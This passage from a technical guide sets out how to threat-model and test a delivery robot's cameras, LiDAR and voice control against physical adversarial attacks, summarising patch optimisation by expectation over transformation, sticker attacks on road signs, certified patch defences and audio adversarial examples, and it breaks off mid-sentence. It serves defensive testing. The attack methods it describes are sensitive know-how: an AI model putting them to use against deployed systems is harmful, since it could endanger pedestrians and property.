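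*RedPhys* gives testers no feedback. They prepare each attack offline, using other models, and present it to the target once. This reasonably models a passer-by with one chance, but it underestimates someone who has rented an identical robot and can practise on it. The threat model should describe these two attackers separately, because the second gets plenty of feedback while preparing and very little during the attack.

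The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. They report that the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. For the robot, it is better to state the hours of preparation, equipment cost, skill required and number of attempts on the target.

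### Source of the input and evidence left behind

The chatbot's operator can trace a message to an account and suspend that account, but nobody has to log in to tape a note to a door or play a recording as the robot goes by. Nagaraja and colleagues analyse their robot with STRIDE, a checklist of threats that includes spoofing (pretending to be someone else) and repudiation (denying responsibility for an action). Their table marks both as relevant to every outside party, including the physical environment.

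The assessor should write that anyone within range can supply input and that the operator can't identify or block them. Account suspensions and limits on messages per user no longer count as controls. That makes a separate check on the parcel lock, such as a code from the recipient's phone, more important.

A chatbot's log contains the attack word for word, but a robot's log may contain only the result, such as "no obstacle", because storing all the raw video would take far more space. Some attacks leave evidence at the scene, but a light or sound disappears as soon as the attacker switches it off. Saved records can also mislead an investigator. The attack in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* exploits natural damage, so an altered sign might just look old, and an ultrasonic command might appear in the transcript as an ordinary spoken one.

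"The operator logs all inputs" needs rewriting to specify which raw data the robot keeps, how long it keeps the data, and whether an investigator can match the data to the robot's decisions. If the robot deletes its video after a minute, the operator may have nothing to examine by the time someone reports a problem.

### Repair

A chatbot's operator can often block a known phrase on the same day, although a reworded attack may still get through. The time needed to fix a sensor problem depends on its cause. If the microphone's circuits respond to ultrasound, the supplier may have to replace the microphone in every robot it has sold. If the sign recogniser misreads signs with stickers on them, the supplier has to retrain it and then check that it still recognises ordinary signs.

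*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of remotely operated four-legged robots, warns that improved LiDAR designs do not eliminate attacks on the scanner. It also cites research in which combining a camera with LiDAR, a form of sensor fusion, kept the success rate of naive spoofing below 5%, but more sophisticated attacks on long-range tracking remained effective. A supplier that presents sensor fusion as a fix should therefore say which of these attacks it tested.

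The repair field should list the part that needs changing, the estimated time to change it across the whole fleet, and what the robots will do until then. For example, turning off voice unlocking by remote update would protect parcels while the supplier works on new microphones.

### Harm

For the chatbot, harm occurs when someone obtains data or acts on a bad answer. Nagaraja and colleagues make safety a primary security objective alongside the traditional confidentiality, integrity and availability, because their robot can hit people and damage equipment. Alshammari and colleagues give more specific goals for attacks on delivery robots, such as changing the destination, replacing the parcel with something dangerous, making the robot crash into people or stealing maps of a building.

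A wrong model output may cause none of these harms. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which some attacks made a component miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system. A tester who measures only the robot's missed detections may overstate the danger.

Ranking attacks by the type of error they cause in the model can also understate the danger. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* treats attacks that hide an object mainly as disruptions to service, and attacks that produce a chosen wrong label as more powerful. That ranking makes sense when a car misreads a stop sign as a higher speed limit, but less so for the robot's person detector, because missing a pedestrian is probably the worst error it can make.

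The harm field should therefore describe something a tester can observe, such as "the robot touches a pedestrian" or "the robot enters the road against a red signal". It should also name anything that might still prevent the harm, such as the LiDAR or the emergency stop, so that the tester leaves it switched on.

### How likely a physical attack is

An assessor also has to decide which attacks deserve the most testing, which depends partly on how likely they are. Vassilev and colleagues describe two cases of real evasion attacks. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks that several US state agencies used. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed images or videos of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, according to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey used wigs and fake driving licences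 to get past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

The 80,000 figure counts attempts rather than successes. It is strong evidence that people will try to deceive a camera when they can make money from it, so the robot's face check needs careful testing. It is much weaker evidence of how often someone will put a sticker on a road sign, which usually earns them nothing.

The other case involves a commercial detector of phishing pages. Human analysts reviewed the pages that the detector was unsure about. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such pages. The attackers had used simple methods, such as cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than optimisation.

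Apruzzese and colleagues did this research, and their own slides list about 9,000 uncertain samples for July 2022. Neither total gives a reliable attack rate, because the team looked closely at only a small subset. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the tactics that two researchers assigned to the 100 pages. The most common tactic, which appears 25 times, involved the style of the company's name. Blurry logos appear 23 times, cropping 20 and masking 3. The counts total 147, so some pages combined several tactics. Yuan and colleagues caution that the researchers inferred these tactics from the pages and couldn't ask the attackers.

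Apruzzese and colleagues argue from such cases that real attackers rarely compute gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found none caused by adversarial examples. They also point out that an attacker faces a whole system, not just one model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has four layers, and the first layers block attacks that need many queries. Attackers also choose the cheapest method that works, yet only 3 of the 88 adversarial machine learning papers they reviewed put a monetary cost on an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to cover the whole system and include the cost of people's time.

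*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already found it unclear how the standard threat model in research applied to deployed systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extended the argument to software that detects network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a model's gradients or query it freely, so simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are the more practical attack. Grosse and colleagues agree that researchers often assume attackers have more access than is realistic, but found that the assumptions behind all six kinds of attack they studied, including evasion, hold for some systems in use.

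This argument is convincing about what attackers usually do, but it doesn't make worst-case testing unnecessary. Gradients help find a weakness quickly, but an attacker may find the same weakness by other means. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, but otherwise works much like the gradient-based attacker. Weak tests can also make a bad defence look good. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) broke seven of nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year.

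Worst-case tests matter most where a failure could injure someone, because even a rare attack may be unacceptable. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots makes 20 trips per robot each day, for a total of 7.3 million trips a year. If one trip in a million ended in a successful attack, the fleet would suffer about seven a year. Seven collisions with pedestrians would be a serious safety problem, even though a chatbot's operator could probably tolerate seven bad answers.

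Comparing the effort of different attacks still helps an assessor decide what to test. Someone who wants to block the pavement can stand in front of the robot or tip it over, so an elaborate patch that only makes it stop deserves little attention. An adversarial attack is more attractive if it works from a distance, escapes notice or affects every robot that passes. For each goal, the tester should try the simplest methods first, such as covering a sign or holding up a photograph. White-box attacks are worth the extra effort for functions whose failure could injure someone, such as detecting people and recognising crossing signals.

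### What incident counts leave out

Low incident counts are weak evidence that physical attacks are rare. ID.me could count attempts because it checked every applicant. Analysts found the phishing pages by reviewing those the detector had classified with low confidence. Optimisation is one way to produce pages that the detector misclassifies with high confidence. Analysts would not have reviewed those pages, so the sample probably misses some of the most effective attacks.

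The robot could miss its attackers in the same way. If it fails to detect the person with the patterned bag, its log may show a clear pavement. An investigator might reasonably blame poor lighting and record the collision as an ordinary malfunction. OWASP's incident weighting and ATLAS's maturity labels don't solve this problem, because both depend on attacks that people have noticed or demonstrated.

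Apruzzese and colleagues call for research on the forensics of adversarial examples and concede that real attackers might compute gradients, though no one can prove it yet. Their search dates from early 2023 at the latest, so it cannot rule out later incidents. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 discussed here show what an attacker could do, but they don't measure how often anyone does it.

Missing logs are not evidence of hidden attacks, and the assessor shouldn't invent a probability to fill the gap. It is more honest to rate likelihood by what the attacker would gain, what the attack would cost and how many people could carry it out, and to record that the rating is a judgement. The supplier can improve the rating later if the robot keeps enough raw sensor data to investigate near misses.

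The table below gives a completed threat model for the robot. The distances, sizes and times are illustrative, and an assessor would replace them with values from the actual robot and its routes.

| Field | Chatbot | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain data or harmful text | Steal a parcel, send the robot to the wrong address, block a pavement or injure someone |
| Access | An account | A clear view of the camera or LiDAR within 15 m, or a position within 5 m of the microphone; no contact with the robot. Interference with satellite positioning may come from farther away |
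| Knowledge | Replies from the model | Passer-by: only what the robot visibly does. Prepared attacker: an identical robot and a copy of its sign recogniser and person detector, but not the exact angle or lighting during the attack |
| Limits on the change | 4,000 characters | Printed objects up to 50 cm wide that work from 3 to 10 m and up to 30° off centre; sound up to 70 decibels at the microphone |
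| Feedback | Every reply, within seconds | Passer-by: one attempt. Prepared attacker: 100 hours of private trials, then up to five attempts in the street, seeing only how the robot moves |
| Source of the input | A logged user whom the operator can block | Anyone in the street; the operator cannot identify or block them |
| Evidence | The full text of each message | Model outputs for 30 days; raw video and sound for 10 minutes unless the robot brakes hard or a person reports a problem |
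| Repair | A filter update within a day | Remote shutdown of voice unlocking within an hour; retraining and retesting in six weeks; new microphones in six months |
| Harm | Leaked data or a harmful answer | Contact with a pedestrian, entry into the road against a red signal, or release of a parcel to the wrong person, measured with all sensors and safety controls running |
| Likelihood | Frequent attempts, estimated from logs | Parcel theft: high, because it pays. Blocking the pavement: high, but mostly by crude means. Injury through a designed patch: low but uncertain; test the worst case because of the severity |

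## Testing camera-based recognition against altered objects

The threat model for the delivery robot allows printed objects up to 50 cm wide that work from 3 to 10 metres and up to 30° off centre. If a tester designs a pattern within those limits and pastes it into stored photographs, the person detector's failure rate would be poor evidence of how the pattern would work on a real bag, because many perturbations that work in a digital image stop working once someone prints and photographs them.

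### Why printing can ruin a perturbation

The printer, the light, the lens and the camera's sensor all change a pattern's colours before the model receives them. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, a 2016 study of face recognition, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled the model every time when they could alter the whole face in a digital image, changing each pixel by 1.7 on average. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times as large as that change.

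Movement causes a second problem. An attacker who computes a perturbation for one photograph relies on each change landing on a particular pixel. If the camera moves half a metre, the object's size, position and angle in the image change, and the perturbation no longer lands on the pixels it was calculated for. Standard digital methods also alter the background, as Eykholt and colleagues point out, but an attacker cannot alter the street behind a road sign to suit every camera angle.

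### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solve both problems by including the viewing conditions in the attacker's calculation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one altered object that works on average across many simulated views:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\big]$$

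Here *x* is the object's original colouring and *x′* is the altered colouring. Each *t* simulates a view by turning the colouring into the picture a camera might take from a particular distance and angle in particular light. *T* is the distribution from which the attacker draws these views. *P* is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label *y\**, and 𝔼 is the average over the views. Because of the logarithm, a view in which the attack fails badly counts heavily against the altered colouring.

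The second half of the formula keeps the change inconspicuous. The function *d* measures the visible difference between the altered and original objects in the same view, and λ sets how much that difference matters. An attacker who doesn't mind a garish pattern can make λ very small.

The computer draws a batch of random views, works out how each colour should change to improve the average, adjusts the colours slightly and repeats with new views. For objects they intended to print, Athalye and colleagues varied the brightness from half to double, allowed any rotation, and added camera noise and errors in each colour. They varied the simulated camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 units.

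The choice of *T* directly affects a test. Athalye and colleagues offer no guarantee for views outside the chosen range, and found that a wider range generally requires a larger perturbation. If a tester optimises a patch for 3 metres and it fails at 10, the detector may be robust, or the tester may have optimised for the wrong distance. For the robot, *T* should cover the full 3 to 10 metres and 30°, and the test report should state the range.

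Eykholt and colleagues average over real photographs as well as simulated changes because they think simulation alone may miss some physical effects. Athalye and colleagues object that taking and preparing enough photographs may be expensive, or infeasible for many objects. An assessor can reasonably prefer photographs when the supplier has a robot available, since pictures from the robot's own camera include the effects of its lens and sensor.

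Optimising over many views helps an attacker make a good patch but doesn't measure how well the finished patch works. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that a patch is fixed once someone has put it up, and its effect then depends on the camera's path, the distance, the target's pose and the surroundings. The tester has to measure that effect under those conditions.

### The early experiments

Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames for about $0.22 a pair. To keep the pattern effective when printed and photographed, they penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture poorly, and colours their printer couldn't reproduce. Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. The team took 30 to 50 photographs per session and tested two face recognition networks,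 one they had trained to recognise 10 people and another they had trained to recognise 143.

When a wearer only wanted to avoid recognition, the frames worked in 80% to 100% of photographs. One wearer needed larger frames to reach this range against the smaller network, because the standard frames fooled it in none of his photographs. Success at impersonating a particular person varied much more, with rates of 100%, 100%, 88%, 88%, 16% and 16% across six pairings of wearer and network. In the digital version of the test, impersonation with frames had succeeded every time against both networks.

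The acceptance threshold also made a large difference. When the team required at least 85% or 90% confidence, depending on the network, both of the 16% results fell to zero and one of the 88% results fell to 48%. Leaving the threshold out of a test report could therefore change the conclusion drawn about the same attack. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) later reported more robust and less conspicuous frames.

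Eykholt and colleagues tested their road signs in two stages. First they photographed each sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60° off centre. Then they filmed it with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), and classified every tenth frame. They used two classifiers of their own, one trained on American signs and the other mostly on German ones.

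| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary photographs | Frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers made to look like "love" and "hate" graffiti | American | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The figures count only cases where the classifier gave the attacker's chosen speed limit. Movement made the attack less successful against one classifier and slightly more successful against the other, so an attack can succeed more often on the road than in the laboratory. The road results are reported with more decimal places than the data justify, because the frames came from only two videos per test and neighbouring frames look much alike.

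The team cropped every picture by hand so that the sign always filled the frame in the same way. When they cropped more randomly, the stickers succeeded on average 70% of the time against the American classifier and 60% against the German one. A real vehicle has to find the sign before it can classify it, so hand-cropping probably made the attack look more reliable than it would be on the road.

Athalye and colleagues extended the method to three-dimensional objects. They 3D-printed a turtle designed to make an image classifier label it a rifle and a baseball designed to be labeled an espresso, then photographed each one 100 times while moving around it. The classifier gave the chosen label to 82% of the turtle photographs and 59% of the baseball photographs. It correctly identified the turtle in 2% and the baseball in 10%, and gave another wrong label to the rest. It had classified unaltered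 prints of both objects correctly every time.

These three experiments showed that a printed object can fool a model from many viewpoints. In all of them, the attacker knew the model's internals, and none tested a printed object against a complete product. Researchers soon disagreed about whether the results applied to other kinds of model. *Adversarial camera stickers* reports that Lu and colleagues found the sign stickers did not fool the leading object detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues responded that an improved version of their attack did work on detectors.

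### Results on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. A much larger test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) suggests that such results don't transfer reliably between cars.

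Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the recognition system, including one by Eykholt's team. Since they couldn't inspect the cars' software, they designed each attack pattern on one of two substitute recognition models. They drove towards the signs at 5 mph on a car park roof, on sunny afternoons, and repeated each test three times.

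Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute model and car function. Attacks worked in 2 of the 30 (6.7%), while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Both successes involved the same car's stop-sign recognition, and both attacks worked in all three runs. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

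The 6.7% average would understate the risk to the vulnerable car. Wang and colleagues tried six attacks on its stop-sign function, and two worked every time. An attacker who could rent that car model would try all six and keep one that worked. The team designed the two successful attacks on different substitute models, and each attack failed when designed on the other model. A tester who uses only one substitute model could therefore easily miss a working attack.

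The team estimated that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems too high, because it counts all sales by five brands, although the team tested one model from each of four brands. It also assumes that models within a brand behave alike.

#### A car that remembers signs

Wang and colleagues also found a likely reason for the low success rate. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second. When the researchers then hid the sign for a minute and drove past its position, these cars still responded as if it were there. An attacker trying to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to prevent detection throughout the approach, while one trying to make a false sign appear needs to succeed only once.

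Suppose the camera can recognise a sign from distance *d*, the vehicle travels at speed *v*, and the software needs time *t* to memorise a sign. The approach then contains *m* = *d*/(*vt*) chances to memorise it. If the attack succeeds with the same probability *f* at each chance, the simplest form of the team's calculation is

$$\text{hiding} = f^{\,m}, \qquad \text{false sign} = 1-(1-f)^m$$

If the delivery robot had such a memory, recognised signs from 15 metres, moved at 1.5 metres a second and took one second to memorise a sign, *m* would be 10. A patch with a 90% probability of hiding the sign at each of those 10 opportunities would keep it hidden for the whole approach only 35% of the time. A false sign with a 20% probability of registering at each opportunity would register at least once on 89% of approaches.

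When Wang and colleagues applied the full version of this formula to their own measurements of the reproduced attacks, average success rates of 57%, 87% and 48% fell to 7%, 45% and 5%. Those attacks had full access to the research models. The formula treats each chance as independent, but a patch that works at 12 metres probably works at 11 as well, so the formula may exaggerate the difficulty of hiding a sign. It also doesn't apply to systems without this kind of memory, such as the fourth car.

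The early experiments are good evidence that a product could have this weakness, but an assessor can't use their success rates to predict how often an attack will work on a particular product. That requires a test of the actual robot, with its own software running from camera to brakes.

#### Newer patches

Research since then has mostly made patches more practical. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patches that follow the edge of a road sign without covering the digits and arrows, which drivers look at. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports high success rates with patches that were printed and photographed, then placed in real scenes. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) sets out a test for patches on or around parked and moving vehicles, seen from 40 and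 60 metres above in sun and shade.

The closest match to the patterned bag is *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), in which people wear printed patches that hide them from detectors. It reports high success rates over a range of distances and angles. These attacks were on detection models, and the commercial car results suggest that the success rates may not carry over to a complete machine. They are still a good reason to test the robot's person detector with a current patch as well as the 2017 stickers.

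### A test procedure

NIST's paragraph on physically realizable attacks gives examples but no test procedure, and Eykholt and colleagues found no standard one when they designed theirs. The procedure below combines the useful parts of these experiments and applies them to the bag that hides a person from the robot.

The tester should first state the attack's goal precisely enough that two people watching the same trial would agree on the result. The turtle attack succeeded in 82% of photographs if the goal is the label "rifle", but in 98% if any wrong label counts. For the bag, the main goal is to make the robot touch the pedestrian or fail to stop at a set distance. The tester should also record whether the detector missed the person, because the LiDAR may prevent a collision even when it does. A padded dummy can replace the person in the moving trials if the detector reliably recognises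 it without the patch.

The next step is to **decide what the attacker knows**. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, separates knowledge of the training data from knowledge of the network's design, and records whether the attacker needs a new pattern for each person. The same details are useful for the bag. A pattern that hides anyone who carries it is more dangerous than one made for a single person's build and clothes. The prepared attacker in the robot's threat model has a copy of the person detector, so the main test should be white-box. If the supplier won't release the model, the tester should design patches using at least two different substitute models and state that the result may underestimate this attacker.

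The tester should then **vary distance, angle and light** across the whole range in the threat model. Stationary tests could use 3, 5 and 10 metres, angles of 0°, 15° and 30°, and sun, shade and dusk, for 27 conditions in all. Moving tests should follow, with the robot approaching at its normal speed. The tester should measure the light instead of writing "daytime". Wang and colleagues did this and kept their tests between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, which made the runs comparable but left out dusk, rain and headlights. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) criticises research on patches for ignoring such natural disturbances.

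If the robot has a defence, the tester should include an attack adapted to it. For example, a supplier might randomly resize or rotate each picture before the model receives it, hoping to disrupt the pattern. Athalye and colleagues explain that an attacker can include those random changes in *T* and design a patch that survives them.

Every condition also needs **an unaltered control**. Eykholt and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if their classifier read the ordinary sign correctly from the same distance and angle:

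$$\text{success rate}=\frac{\text{ordinary sign read correctly and altered sign read as the target}}{\text{ordinary sign read correctly}}$$

Without this rule, a tester might attribute a failure to the patch when poor light caused it. For the robot, the control is the same person carrying a plain bag of the same size. A second control, with random colours on the bag, would show whether the designed pattern works any better than an ordinary bright one. Sharif and colleagues found, surprisingly, that digitally adding randomly coloured spectacles to photographs was enough to stop Face++, a commercial service, from recognising the faces in several of them.

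Finally, the tester should **report success for each condition**. The "love" and "hate" stickers succeeded in 10 of 15 photographs overall, but in only one of five taken from 5 feet, compared with two of three from 10 feet and all seven from 15 feet or more. A vehicle has to react well before it is 5 feet from a stop sign, so the attack worked best at the distances that matter most for safety. *The Unseen Adversaries* lists a measure that averages attack success over many transformations. This average is useful for comparing patches, but a safety assessment also needs the result for the worst condition.

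### How many trials are enough

Suppose the tester tries the bag 20 times in one condition and the detector finds the person every time. If the patch really works with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

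For *n* = 20, *p* is 0.139, so the patch could work about 14% of the time and still have failed in all 20 trials. If 100 people a year carried such a bag in front of the robots, the detector might miss about 14 of them.

| Trials without a successful attack | True success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row applies to each of the 28 combinations that failed in the study by Wang and colleagues. They argue that significance can't be calculated for a single combination because all three results were the same, which makes the variance zero, but the formula above doesn't use variance. Three failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 63%, and by the same reasoning three successes show only that the rate is above about 37%. The study's overall finding that most attacks transfer poorly is therefore better supported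 than its result for any one combination of car and attack.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* uses 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. This is enough to identify a strong attack, since 20 successes in 20 trials would put the true success rate above 86%, but it is a weak basis for declaring a detector safe. If none of the 20 attacks succeeds, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, and if one succeeds, it could be as high as about 22%.

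The calculation assumes the trials are independent. Twenty frames from one video, or twenty photographs from a tripod, are closer to one trial than to twenty. The tester should return the robot and the person to their starting positions before each trial, and should use several printed copies of the patch because colours vary between prints.

Combining results from different conditions doesn't solve the problem of small samples. If each of the 27 conditions has 20 trials and no successes, the limit on the average success rate across all 540 trials is about 0.6%, but that average applies only to this mixture of conditions. The limit for each condition is still 14%, and an attacker can choose to stand where the patch works best.

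Time limits how many trials are practical. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to test 14 signs with three runs each, and estimated that 30 runs would take at least 10 hours, by which time the light would have changed. A tester can reduce this problem by alternating attack and control trials, so that the light changes in the same way for both, and by spreading the work over several days. It also makes sense to concentrate trials on the most dangerous conditions. The tester could run 20 trials per condition to identify the most dangerous distance, angle and light, then run 299 new trials there.

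### What the defences cover

A supplier may present a defence as a substitute for some of this testing. Whether that is reasonable depends on the kind of change the defence covers.

Adversarial training with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel does not guarantee that a model will resist stickers. Also training on patches would probably help against similar patches, but without a guarantee, so the tester still has to try new patterns, sizes and positions.

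Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee only up to a limit on the total change to a picture, and a sticker can far exceed that limit. In a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, with colour values from 0 to 1, a patch of 5 × 5 pixels covers 2.4% of the picture and contains 75 colour values. If the patch turns from black to white, the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is √75, or about 8.7. Changing every value in the picture by 8/255 gives only about 1.7. If a supplier's certificate covered a total change of 1.0, each value in the patch could change by about 29 levels out of 255 on average, which might cover a faint stain but not a black and white sticker.

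Certified patch defences assume a different limit on the attacker, who may change the pixels inside one region in any way but nothing outside it. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) studied PatchCleanser, a defence of this kind that works with any image classifier.

PatchCleanser covers part of the image with a blank square mask and runs the classifier on the result. It repeats this with 36 masks, arranged so that at least one fully covers the attacker's patch, wherever it is. If all 36 labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority, keeps that mask in place and adds every other mask in turn. If the differing label stays the same throughout, PatchCleanser returns it. If no differing label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

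The guarantee holds if the classifier labels the unaltered picture correctly under each mask alone and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. When an attacker adds a patch, one of the masks will cover it completely, so the classifier will process exactly the same masked picture as it would without the patch and give the correct label. The same is true of every pair that includes that mask. A wrong label can't pass the second round, because one of the masks added in that round will cover the patch and restore the correct label.

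On German road signs, this guarantee covered only 1.7% and 4.8% of the test pictures with ordinarily trained classifiers. A mask large enough to cover a patch can also cover the digits on a sign, and without them a speed limit of 30 looks the same as one of 80. Saxena and colleagues raised the certified shares to 53.5% and 60.0% by training the classifiers on masked pictures.

| Measure, for the better classifier | Ordinary training | Training on masked pictures |
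|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered signs, without the defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Correct on unaltered signs, with the defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Correct on signs with a patch, with the defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified against any patch within the limit | 4.8% | 60.0% |

An assessor should give more weight to the 60.0% than to the 85.7%, because it holds for any patch within the limit, including one adapted to the defence. The 85.7% comes from an attack on the undefended classifier, so an attacker who designed a patch against the defence might do better. The study is small, with 2,000 test pictures, one training run per setting and only digital patches. The supplier would have to repeat the certification on pictures from the robot's own camera.

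The certificate covers only one square patch occupying 2.4% of the picture. *CertMask* (2025), a competing defence, reports results for squares of up to 3%. If a sign 60 cm wide fills the picture, a 2.4% patch is about 9 cm wide, while the robot's threat model allows printed objects up to 50 cm. The certificate also excludes Sharif's standard spectacle frames, which weren't square and covered about 6.5% of the face image. Nor does it cover the stop-sign attack, which used a set of separate stickers, or the patches in *The Outline of Deception*, which run around the edge of the sign.

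PatchCleanser also makes recognition slower and less accurate. It runs the classifier between 36 and 666 times for each picture, which could be too slow for a robot that has to brake. Even with the special training, the defended classifier misread 6.3% of unaltered signs, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary undefended classifier.

A supplier could reasonably use such a certificate to reduce testing with single small stickers on road signs. The patterned bag would still need just as much testing, because PatchCleanser protects a classifier that labels a whole picture, while the robot's person detector also has to locate people within it. For the signs, the adapted test should use attacks just outside what the certificate covers, such as a patch slightly too large for one mask and two small patches placed far apart.

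## Testing speech recognition and voice control against hostile sound

The delivery robot obeys spoken commands such as "stop" and "open". An attacker could make it act on a command that nobody gave, or miss one that somebody did. There are three ways to do this with its microphone:

- An altered recording sounds normal to a person, but a speech recogniser transcribes it as something else.
- A hidden command is clear to the recogniser, but people hear only noise or nothing at all.
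- A hardware attack uses ultrasound or light to make the microphone itself produce a voice signal.

An ultrasonic command is both a hidden attack and a hardware attack. The assessor should record it as a hardware attack because the fix may involve new microphones.

Anyone on the pavement can already shout "stop", so an attacker gains little by hiding that command. The more serious risks are that the robot obeys an "open" command nobody nearby notices, or fails to recognise a pedestrian's "stop".

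### Altered recordings and the decibel measure

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made a white-box attack on DeepSpeech, then a leading speech recogniser. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames a second and estimates, for each frame, the probability of every letter, a space or a blank. Software then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". Many sequences of frames can produce the same phrase, and the attacker wants their combined probability to be as high as possible. The search minimises

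$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

Here *x* is the recording, δ is the perturbation and *t* is the phrase the attacker wants. The loss ℓ falls as *t* becomes more probable, and *c* weights this loss against the size of the perturbation. Whenever the search succeeds, the attacker lowers the loudness limit τ and searches again, until no quieter perturbation works.

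Carlini and Wagner measure loudness by comparing the largest value in the perturbation with the largest value in the recording:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" tested an attack on 100 recordings, with 10 wrong target phrases for each, and counted a success only when the transcript matched the target exactly. The attack succeeded every time, with an average distortion of −31 dB. At that level, the perturbation's peak amplitude is roughly 3% of the speech's (10^(−31/20) ≈ 0.028).

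| What the attack on DeepSpeech achieved | Typical distortion | Share of the recording's amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Speech transcribed as silence | Below −45 dB | Under 0.6% |
| Speech transcribed as a chosen phrase | −31 dB | 3% |
| The same, still working after added random noise | About −21 dB | 9% |
| Classical music transcribed as a chosen phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech transcribed as a chosen phrase, still working after MP3 compression | About −16 dB | 16% |

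Silence needed the smallest change, which is bad news for a robot that has to respond to "stop".

The results varied widely around the average, with a 95% interval from −45 to −15 dB, or 0.6% to 18% of the recording's amplitude. The measure also compares only the loudest moment of the perturbation with the loudest moment of the recording. A perturbation that peaks at 280 may go unnoticed under a shouted word but stand out in the pause after it, when the recording drops to 50. A supplier therefore can't use a decibel figure alone to show that people wouldn't notice an attack.

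Researchers have disagreed about how audible the perturbations are, even for the same kind of attack. Carlini and Wagner called theirs nearly inaudible. A year later, *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reported that people could easily identify the perturbations in existing targeted attacks. Its own method uses auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies hard to hear. The researchers put the perturbation where the speech would mask it and confirmed with human listeners that it was effectively imperceptible. The recognizer still transcribed every target sentence in full. A masked perturbation could be louder in decibels than an unmasked one and still be harder to notice.

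In 2018, Carlini and Wagner found that the one-step gradient method, which is quick and common in image testing, could spoil a transcript but couldn't produce a chosen phrase, so a supplier that tried only this method has weak evidence that its system resists planted commands. Carlini and Wagner also reduced the average distortion to −38 dB with a better loss function, but those recordings worked reliably only with a simple way of turning letter probabilities into text. The tester therefore needs the robot's complete speech software, including the part that chooses the final words.

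### From the loudspeaker to the transcript

The recordings that Carlini and Wagner made stopped working when they played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them again. Even very slight random noise was enough to break most of them, according to *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019). In a simple model, the microphone records

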